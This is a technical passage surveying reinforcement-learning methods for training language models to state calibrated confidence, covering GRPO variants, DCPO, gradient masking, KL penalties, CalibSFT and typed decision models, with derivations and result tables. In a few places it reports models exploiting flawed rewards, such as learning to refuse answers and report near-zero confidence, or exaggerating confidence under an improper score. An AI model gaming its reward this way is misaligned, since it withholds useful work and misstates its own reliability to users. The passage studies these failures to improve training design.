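In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions. With two responses per question during training, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time. Its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight responses, the error was 0.18 under GRPO and 0.08 under Team-GRPO. A separate test used open-ended writing, again with two responses per prompt during training. The average number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.3 to 2.7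 under GRPO and rose to 4.6 under Team-GRPO.

### Calibration terms computed from the group

Gao and colleagues' identity applies directly to confidence, although they did not study it. In the simplest case, every response in the group receives the same bonus. Centring removes this bonus completely, because the bonus raises each reward and the group mean by the same amount.

*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a bonus when training models to answer questions about images. Each response received a task reward, a Brier score, and a bonus if its group's ECE was lower than the previous group's. According to the paper's formulas, the bonus cannot affect any advantage, yet the paper reports an ECE of 0.085 with the bonus and 0.139 without it. Either the code differs from the formulas or something else caused the improvement, such as variation between training runs.

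Using the success rate as a target has a less obvious effect. Take a group of two, and score each report against the other response's outcome. A right answer raises the response's own task reward by 1. It also changes the other response's calibration score by 2q − 1, where q is the other response's report. With α = −1, the total gain from being right is

1 − (2q − 1) = 2 − 2q.

If the other response reports 0.9, this is only 0.2. A right answer raises the score the other response gets for its high confidence, which lowers the reward for the right answer after centring.

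| Other response's report | Gain from a right answer, α = −1 (centred) | α = 0 | α = +1 (Team-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

The effect shrinks quickly in larger groups. With eight responses that all report 0.9, the gain is still 0.89 if each of the other seven has an even chance of being right. The effect does not distort the reports at any group size, because one response's report does not affect another's reward.

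Team-GRPO is the wrong remedy for this term because it would credit a response for making the others' reports accurate, even if it did so by answering wrongly. Suppose eight responses all report 0.1 but their usual success rate is 90 percent. A wrong answer brings the group's success rate closer to the reports, so Team-GRPO would reward it. Gao and colleagues also describe a version with α = 0, which credits a response only for its own reward and treats the others as fixed. Developers usually want this version for a confidence target.

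### Contests between forecasters

Comparing forecasts with each other is much older than GRPO. Many forecasting competitions give a prize only to the forecaster with the best score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rewards extreme reports, a problem Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed in 2007.

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and another believes the chance is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event does not happen, so they expect to win 20 percent of the time. Reporting slightly more than 0.9 would raise that to 80 percent, because the first forecaster would then win whenever the event happens.

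Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way in winning a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games, run by the machine-learning site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Standard GRPO with two forecasts of the same event is also this kind of contest, because only the order of their scores affects the advantages.

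Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution builds on a payment rule that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. Under that rule, each forecaster receives their own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the honest report is still best.

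This is also the centred advantage, apart from a constant factor. Centred training is therefore also a competition between forecasts, but the size of the winning margin matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model this way, comparing several forecasts of the same event without dividing by their standard deviation.

To award a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues turn these differences into the odds of a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

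1/n + (own score − average of the others' scores)/n.

In the example, with 1 added to the Brier score, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 0.505 probability of winning if they report 0.8 and 0.494 if they report 0.95. Truthful reporting gives the higher chance, but the better forecaster is only slightly more likely to win the lottery. For several independent events, the organizers can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

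Dividing each score by the total of all the scores to get winning probabilities breaks the incentive to report truthfully. The total differs between outcomes, so the same improvement in score counts for more under one outcome than the other. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.8 and a rival reports 0.8, the forecaster's best report is about 0.7. Dividing by the total therefore shifts this report towards the less likely outcome, whereas dividing by the standard deviation usually shifts reports towards the more likely one.

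## Separate training signals for the answer and the confidence

GDPO standardizes the task reward and the confidence score separately, but then adds them and applies the total to every token of the response. A developer can instead give the reasoning and answer tokens an advantage based only on the task reward, and the confidence tokens an advantage based only on the scoring rule. This is a form of *gradient masking*, because the code sets each advantage to zero on the tokens it should not affect.

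For example, a response that answers 1711 with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81 under the running reward, and all its tokens get that reward. With masking, the answer tokens get 0, as for any wrong answer, and only the confidence tokens get −0.81.

Masking removes the limit on the weight λ. When the two rewards are summed, the tokens that choose the answer receive p + λG(p) on average if the report is honest, so a large λ can give an answer that is predictably wrong a higher average reward than one that might be right. With masking, those tokens receive p on average at any λ, and λ only sets how strongly training adjusts the confidence. The honest report is still best because the model has already written its answer when it states its confidence.

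Separate training signals make even the log score usable. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) added the log score to the task reward, and the model often learned to refuse to answer and to report a confidence near zero. When they applied the log score only to the confidence part of the response, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.7 percent of MATH500 problems after 512 training steps and 76.7 percent after 1,024. With the Brier score, it solved 75.1 percent after 512 steps.

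Masking does not isolate the answer completely, because the same parameters produce both parts of the response. Masking also works only while the task reward is present. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model to answer correctly, then on the confidence reward alone. The model's responses became very short. When it was given the problem of finding x so that two vectors are parallel, its response was a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context.

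### What the reasoning no longer earns

Masking also removes a useful incentive to check answers. In the earlier length-penalty example, checking an answer improved the expected Brier score by 0.125 without making the answer more likely to be right. Under the running reward, the tokens that carry out the check receive credit for that improvement. If they are part of the reasoning and the score applies only to the confidence tokens, they receive none.

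The remedy is to put the check after the answer, in a written analysis that gets the same reward as the confidence tokens, as Pavlenko and colleagues do. Such an analysis can improve calibration. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip it, the ECE on HotpotQA-Modified rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while accuracy barely changed.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also scores an analysis separately from the answer, but reads the confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens. In single training runs, accuracy on mathematics was 75.3 percent with the full method, 70.9 percent without the analysis, and 69.6 percent when the model wrote the analysis but received no reward for it. Calibration hardly changed. The benefit of rewarding the analysis was different here, as it seems to have improved the answers, which is possible because the analysis and the answer share parameters.

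### How DCPO works

The best-known method of this kind is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which Ma and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It has three steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a line giving its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
2. The answer earns 1 or 0. The confidence earns minus its absolute distance from a target, which is halfway between the answer's own outcome and the share of right answers in the group.
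3. The code standardizes each reward within the group and applies it only to its own tokens.

If six of eight answers are right, the target confidence is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. A confidence in the wrong format receives an extra penalty of 1. The share of badly formatted responses fell from 1.6 percent to 0.15 percent over 120 training steps.

### Whether the confidence reward is proper

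The DCPO reward is not proper, because expected absolute error is smallest at the median of the target, while an honest report is the mean of the outcome. Suppose every answer to a question has a 0.7 chance of being right and the group is large. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Right answers are more common, so the median target is 0.85, and reporting 0.85 earns a higher expected reward than reporting the honest 0.7.

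The table gives the best reports under absolute error when all answers to a question have the same chance of being right and the model knows that chance. Squared error against any of these targets would make the honest report best.

| Chance of being right | Own outcome as target | DCPO target, large group | DCPO target, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
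| 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Including the group's success rate therefore removes much, but not all, of the exaggeration that absolute error causes. It also pulls the reports for answers of different quality closer together. For the earlier answers A and B, which have chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of being correct, DCPO's best reports in a large group are 0.79 and 0.29.

Ma and colleagues prove that the average confidence on a question should equal the model's accuracy on it, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the absolute error they use. The trained model was still fairly well calibrated, perhaps because training stopped well short of the optimum. The distortion is also small for answers that are almost certainly right or wrong.

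### Results with Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in groups of eight. The table shows accuracy, in percent, and ECE, both averaged over five benchmarks: MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| Task reward, no confidence requested | 60.4 | – |
| Task reward, confidence requested at test time | 57.4 | 0.372 |
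| Running reward | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO's rewards without separation | 57.3 | 0.258 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of training on the task reward alone, and it was 4.3 percentage points more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the running reward. Combining DCPO's own rewards lowered accuracy and doubled the ECE (last row), which suggests that separating them matters. With the larger Qwen3-14B, DCPO again had higher average accuracy than the running reward (64.5 versus 59.8 percent) and nearly equal calibration.

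The comparison with the task reward makes the running reward look worse than it is. Just asking the model trained on the task reward for its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points, to within a point of the accuracy of the model trained on the running reward. DCPO's model also stated its confidence, so this effect does not explain DCPO's 4.3-point lead over the running reward. But 2.6 of those points come from the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. On MATH-500, DCPO and the running reward both scored 90.2 percent.

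### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a calibration reward to an accuracy reward loses accuracy because the two rewards pull training in opposing directions. They give each possible response a fixed confidence and define the model's confidence on a question as the average over its responses. They also assume that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. They then prove that if the model is overconfident, the direction that increases accuracy is opposed to the direction that improves calibration.

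Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. The average confidence is 0.90, far above the accuracy of 0.50. Since the model cannot change the confidence attached to a response, it can lower the average only by giving more wrong answers, which have lower confidence.

Damani and colleagues prove that the running reward is highest when the model gives the best answer and reports its confidence honestly. Their theorem assumes that the model can change its confidence while keeping its answer. Under that assumption, the model in the example could report 0.5 for every response without getting any more of them wrong. The theorem is compatible with the earlier result because it describes the best possible behaviour when confidence is free to change, while the earlier result describes a single training step from an overconfident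 starting point with fixed confidences.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on what confidence means. The probability that a model gives to its whole response is closely tied to its choice of answer. Ma and colleagues found that training on the task reward raised this probability from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on AIME problems. Confidence that the model states as a number is less closely tied to that choice. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that changing a model's internal activations just before it answered did not affect its stated confidence. Most of the information about confidence appeared just after the answer, which suggests that the model evaluates its answer in a separate step.

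The proof of conflict also leaves out part of the effect of better answers. Calibration is the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the proof treats accuracy as a constant when working out how to improve calibration. If the model in the example becomes right 60 percent of the time, its average confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.91, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. More generally, replacing one wrong response in a hundred with a right one raises accuracy by 0.01 and average confidence by at most 0.01, so it cannot widen an overconfident model's gap.

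In the running reward, the Brier score cancels part of the task reward, but only when the reported probability is below one half. A model that has learned to report 0.1 on hard problems earns only 0.2 more for a right answer than a wrong one, whereas with masking the difference is always 1.

### How much accuracy a sum costs

Damani and colleagues report much smaller losses in accuracy than Ma and colleagues do. On HotpotQA-Modified, their model was right 62.1 percent of the time with the running reward and 63.0 percent with the task reward alone. On mathematics, the figures were 72.7 and 72.9 percent. On datasets unlike the training data, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the running reward than with the task reward alone for the model trained on HotpotQA-Modified, and 1.6 points lower for the one trained on mathematics.

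Several papers have compared a sum with separate signals directly. The next table gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Experiment | Sum | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 56.5, 0.139 | 60.8, 0.128 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 68.2, 0.159 | 72.2, 0.217 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B, code | 55.3, 0.075 | 57.6, 0.153 |
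| Pavlenko and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 75.0, 0.043 | 75.1, 0.032 |
| Pavlenko and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 68.7, 0.059 | 67.9, 0.030 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 52.8, 0.09 | 49.9, 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, code | 77.4, 0.23 | 77.5, 0.15 |

The second and third rows come from an independent test of DCPO and the running reward, with results averaged over three training runs. The test confirmed DCPO's advantage in accuracy but found it worse calibrated than the running reward, as one might expect from DCPO's improper score. The other experiments found little difference in accuracy, or a small advantage for the sum.

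Dividing by the group's standard deviation may explain some of the disagreement. Pavlenko and colleagues left it out, as Damani and colleagues did, while the two papers that tested DCPO describe GRPO with the division. In a group whose answers are all wrong, the division scales small differences in confidence up to advantages of the usual size. When the answer and confidence rewards are summed, these advantages also apply to the reasoning, so training strengthens whatever reasoning happened to come before a lower confidence. Masking prevents this. But the division cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues kept it and their summed reward did not reduce accuracy.

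Pavlenko and colleagues also centred the confidence score separately for the right and wrong answers in each group. This reduces noise, because a confidence report is then not rewarded merely because the answer before it was right. They warn that small subgroups make the comparison noisier. Small subgroups also shift the best report, because each response counts towards the mean that training subtracts from it. This shrinks the response's advantage, especially in a small subgroup. A lone wrong answer has an advantage of zero, however overconfident its report. If every answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the best report is about 0.71 in groups of 32, the size they used, and 0.76 in groups of eight.

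### Forecasting American football

Masking can also protect the reasoning when there is no separate answer to reward. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state the win probability of the team with the ball at any point in a National Football League game.

Singh and colleagues first used the Brier score to score forecasts against the result of the game, which failed in two ways. A single result is a noisy guide to a probability, so training pulled the forecasts towards whichever result had occurred. They also found that when the model reasoned before forecasting, rewarding the final number made its reasoning incoherent.

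They reduced the noise by replacing the game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. With either target, the best report is the true chance of winning from that situation. But if that chance is 0.7, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of 100 independent past results has one of 0.046. The new target also avoids the distortion from dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the divisor no longer depends on who wins.

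To protect the reasoning, the model was either trained to forecast without reasoning or had its reasoning tokens masked so that the reward adjusted only the forecast. When it forecast without reasoning, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. Its Brier score matched those of the frontier model and a simple statistical table. The market kept a small advantage, which the paper attributes to live information that the others lacked. With masking, the forecast still followed from the reasoning, whereas ordinary training had broken that connection.

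Using the past win rate as the target for confidence can also discourage the model from reporting differences between teams in the same situation. Suppose a situation has an overall win rate of 0.7, made up equally of strong teams with a 0.8 chance of winning and weak teams with a 0.6 chance. The best report is 0.7 for both, even if the model can tell them apart. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that the target is still noisy when few past games resemble the current one.

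Training on single outcomes can work. Turtel and colleagues greatly improved a model's calibration by training it on the outcomes of individual real-world events, without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Training a separate classifier

The most complete separation uses two models. The first learns only to answer, and the second, a *confidence classifier*, then learns to predict whether those answers are right. A proper score gives the classifier an incentive to report its probabilities truthfully. Because the classifier cannot change the answers, the score cannot create an incentive to answer badly, whatever its weight.

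Damani and colleagues trained two such classifiers, one with the log score and one with the Brier score. Each began as a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and took the question and the full solution as input. They also trained a *linear probe*, a much simpler predictor that uses the answering model's internal activations. The table compares these with the running reward. "Other" is the average over datasets unlike the training data.

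| Method | HotpotQA-Modified: ECE, ranking | Other: ECE | Mathematics: ECE, ranking | Other: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, log score | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09, 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.13, 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Running reward | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.25 |

On mathematics, the classifiers were as well calibrated as the model trained with the running reward and clearly better at ranking answers, but they did worse on unfamiliar datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model trained both to answer and to report confidence can reuse what it learned while solving the problem, and that its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve. Li and colleagues saw a more extreme failure to generalize in a probe that predicted success from the question alone. Its ECE was 0.12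 on mathematics, which it had trained on, but 0.71 on code.

Ma and colleagues concluded that calibrating a model after training is not enough, based on their own classifier, which had an ECE of 0.271 and a ranking score of only 0.575. But the classifier's only inputs were token probabilities, and its target was the group's success rate. Right and wrong answers to the same question therefore had the same target, so training did not reward the classifier for telling them apart.

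A classifier that reads the whole solution takes a lot of compute, because it needs a second large model both in training and in use. It also learns from the answers of one fixed version of the first model, so a developer who later improves that model has to collect new answers and retrain the classifier.

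## KL penalties, starting habits and the model's own probabilities

Reinforcement learning often includes the KL penalty mentioned earlier, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a *reference model*, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Developers add it for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as keeping the text fluent. When the reward comes from a learned model, the penalty also keeps responses similar to those that model was trained to score. But it also preserves the reference model's habit of writing some confidence numbers more often than others.

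For a given answer, let ref(q) be the probability that the reference model reports q, and let π(q) be the same probability for the model in training. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(q)/ref(q)), where β sets its strength. The best policy is then a spread of reports instead of a single one:

π(q) is proportional to ref(q) · exp(R(q)/β),

where R(q) is the expected combined reward for reporting q. *EXACT* (2026) derives this in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one report to another must gain nothing, so R(q) − β log(π(q)/ref(q)) has to be the same for every q. Solving for π(q) gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory in 2007 and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

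With a Brier score of weight λ, R(q) is a constant minus λ(q − p)². If the reference model's reports are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, the trained model's reports are too. Their average lies between m and p, and the fraction of the way it has moved from m to p is

2λs²/(β + 2λs²).

Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the reference model's reports have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With λ = 1 and, for illustration, β = 0.04, training moves the average report only 0.005/0.045, or one ninth, of the way from 0.95 to 0.6. The average report is then 0.95 − 0.35/9, or about 0.91, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper and training has reached its optimum.

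| Change to the example | Average report when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| λ = 2 | 0.88 |
| λ = 10 | 0.76 |
| Reference standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.66 |

Raising λ reduces the bias, but in a summed reward the best-effort condition limits λ to at most 1. Masking removes that limit, but even λ = 10 leaves the report far too high. Lowering β works better. A developer could also apply the penalty only to the reasoning and answer tokens, so that for a given answer the penalty doesn't depend on the report.

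You can infer very little about p from a single report of 0.91. As with the linear bonus, you could reverse this bias if you knew the average report, which is 0.844 + p/9. But individual reports vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.047, which corresponds to 0.42 on the scale of p.

An unbiased reference model would not solve the problem either. If it gave every number the same probability, the trained model's reports would scatter around p with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Since no report can exceed 1, the average report at p = 0.95 would be about 0.87.

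Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, following other recent work on reasoning models. Their good calibration results therefore come from training without this bias, and adding a penalty could change those results.

### Reports the model rarely tries

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model could have produced. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but small probabilities still matter in practice, with or without a KL penalty, because the model learns only from the reports sampled during training.

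Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured the confidence models report before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three mostly reported one of a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses.

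They prove that this slows learning. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed list of reports, and let πᵢ be the probability of the i-th. The gradient on that report's *logit* (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) is

πᵢ × (expected score of the report − average score of all reports).

For example, suppose the honest report is 0.6, but the model reports 0.95 in 98 percent of responses and 0.6 in the other 2 percent. The honest report has an expected Brier score 0.1225 higher. The gradient towards it is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.1225, or 0.0024. If the model used the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.031, about 13 times as large. With groups of eight responses, 85 percent of groups would contain no report of 0.6.

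The honest report still has the highest expected reward, so the result concerns how quickly the model learns to give it. That speed matters when training lasts 160 steps, as it did in these experiments.

The Brier score itself also discourages varied reports. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* points out that if a model's reports for the same answer vary, the expected score falls by their variance. Reports with a standard deviation of 0.1 score 0.01 lower on average than always reporting their mean. Training therefore favours settling on one number, possibly before the model has tried better ones.

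When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the running reward, its confidence still responded little to difficulty. The model solved about 91 percent of the problems in MATH-500 and 52 percent in MinervaMath, a harder set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower on MinervaMath. During training with three different confidence rewards, the eight responses to each question contained on average fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values. The ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while the ranking score fell from about 0.72 to about 0.66.

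On separate mathematics benchmarks, the running reward raised the ranking score from 0.72 to 0.82. The fall in ranking elsewhere may partly reflect training with DAPO, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and so removes the questions whose difficulty is easiest to judge. Discarding those groups can also distort confidence by itself. So can dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is part of the advantage formula used in training. The starting habits are therefore probably not the only cause of the remaining miscalibration.

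### Changing the starting point

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the original model.
2. Replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the response's own outcome and the question's success rate.
3. Select equally many responses for each target value. Without this step, 61 percent of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
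4. Train the model to imitate these responses, but for wrong answers train only the confidence tokens, so that the model does not learn the faulty reasoning.

The final training set had 349 responses for each of 100 confidence values. Starting from CalibSFT roughly doubled the number of distinct values the model tried for each question during reinforcement learning. The table shows the average ECE on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight in other subjects.

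| Reinforcement learning method | Mathematics, usual start | Mathematics, CalibSFT start | Other, usual start | Other, CalibSFT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running reward | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| *Confidence Before Answering* | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |

A fifth method also improved, and average accuracy across the five methods rose by more than one percentage point on both sets of benchmarks. The reward was the same on both sides of each comparison, so the improvement came from the extra training and the different starting point.

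The ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. On DROP, a reading benchmark, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136. But the initial low figure was misleading, because the model had reported a confidence close to its average accuracy for nearly every question. The model's ranking score rose from 0.59 to 0.76.

Reinforcement learning is still needed after CalibSFT. CalibSFT selects the same number of responses for each target, which gives low confidences far more weight than they would have on easy questions. After CalibSFT alone, the model answered 95 percent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly but had an ECE of 0.31. At that accuracy, it must have been badly underconfident. Reinforcement learning with the running reward then reduced the ECE to 0.03.

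Damani and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this idea. They first trained their model on 500 examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the analysis of uncertainty. This gave their best calibration on mathematics, but accuracy in other subjects dropped significantly, perhaps because the training erased some of what the model had learned. CalibSFT caused no such drop, possibly because it used the model's own responses.

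### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* uses the relative probability of two reserved tokens as the model's confidence, so the model doesn't have to sample a confidence report as text. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the Brier score can be differentiated directly with respect to it. Training can then follow the gradient to improve the current report, without the model first having to sample a better one.

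*Typed decision models* produce no text. The caller lists the possible answers, such as "spam" and "not spam", and the model returns a probability for each. These probabilities are both the model's answer and its confidence report.

Let q_k be the probability that the model gives to option k, and let a_k be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that during training the model samples option k with probability q_k and receives a reward of a_k. The average reward is then the linear score again, so training on this reward alone pushes the model towards certainty.

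Subtracting the option's own probability from its reward corrects this. The reward for a sampled option becomes a_k − q_k, so a right answer earns less, and a wrong one loses more, if the model was confident in it. Reinforcement learning multiplies this reward by the gradient of log q_k. Averaged over the options the model might sample, the update is

Σ q_k (a_k − q_k) ∇log q_k = Σ (a_k − q_k) ∇q_k = −½ ∇ Σ (q_k − a_k)².

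The first step holds because q_k ∇log q_k equals ∇q_k. The last expression is half the gradient of the Brier score, summed over the options. So on average, the model learns exactly as if training scored all its probabilities, even though each update uses only the outcome of the sampled option.

The derivation holds q_k fixed inside the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning code does this too, because it treats the reward as a constant. If a developer also differentiates through the reward, the best report moves halfway towards equal probabilities. With two options, the best report for a true probability of 0.7 is then 0.6.

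This means the reward fails the honest-report condition. Its expected value is 0 when the model reports 0.7 and 0.02 when it reports 0.6. Training still settles at 0.7, because both options then have an average reward of zero, so training favors neither. But a developer who saved the model version with the highest average reward would tend to choose an underconfident one.

*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses a reward without this quirk. During training, the model draws several options for the same question. The reward gives credit for draws that match the observed outcome and subtracts a term for how often pairs of draws agree. The expected total is the Brier score plus a constant, so the honest report earns the most.

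### Sampled outcomes or known labels

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared this kind of reinforcement learning with direct scoring. The SanSi model is a typed decision model with 1.4 billion parameters that passes its input through the same layers eight times. Both versions began with the same 200 steps of supervised training. The direct-scoring version then trained on the sum of a log score and a Brier score on the known labels. The reinforcement learning version sampled 32 answers per question, and the reward for each answer was its correctness minus the probability the model gave it.

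The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty and centred the rewards without dividing by their standard deviation. Dividing by it would have been harmful because all 32 samples share one right answer.

The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Direct scoring | Correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE, all questions | 0.093 | 0.076 |
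| ECE, near transfer | 0.149 | 0.129 |
| Confident answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |

"Near transfer" means harder or reworded versions of the training tasks. The gap of 0.020 on these tasks is smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.031 and 0.047. Across all questions, reinforcement learning had the lower ECE in every run, but the model it trained was slightly worse at identifying questions that lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

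The improvement in calibration may have come from dropping the log score rather than from sampling. The reward follows the Brier score alone, while direct scoring also included a log score. When Gan and colleagues trained on the log score without the Brier score, the ECE rose to 0.104. They do not report direct training on the Brier score alone, which would have separated the effect of sampling from that of the log score.

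In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) credit the half-gradient result to the developer of an open-source decision model. They argue for direct scoring whenever the right option is known. Direct scoring and reinforcement learning have the same optimum, but reinforcement learning samples options, which adds noise to every update. They would use reinforcement learning when only the chosen action has a visible outcome. For example, an office that sends a court document to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. They did not test the two methods against each other.

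Direct scoring also lets them add a log score, which corrects confident mistakes much faster. If a model gives the right option of two a probability of 0.01, the gradient on its logit is 0.99 under the log score and only 0.02 under the Brier score. The log score's usual danger is that the model will choose an answer that is certain to be wrong, but it cannot do so here because the caller fixes the question and the options. They also keep the Brier score because it is bounded, which limits the influence of mislabelled examples.

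*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes a hybrid training method used by another decision model, Laya. The method adds random noise to the logits, rewards each noisy forecast with proper scores, and adds a direct log score. Training on the noisy forecasts optimizes a smoothed version of the proper scores, which approaches the original as the noise shrinks. Laya's training code also divides the rewards by their standard deviation across a batch, and the noisy-forecast term gradually outweighs the direct log score.

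Antunes and colleagues trained a model with known labels and strictly proper scores, but it was still overconfident on new multiple-choice questions. Its average confidence was 0.865, its accuracy was 0.678 and its ECE was 0.188. They reduced the ECE to 0.033 by dividing all the logits by a single temperature fitted on separate data. The same temperature made the model's probabilities worse on public datasets.
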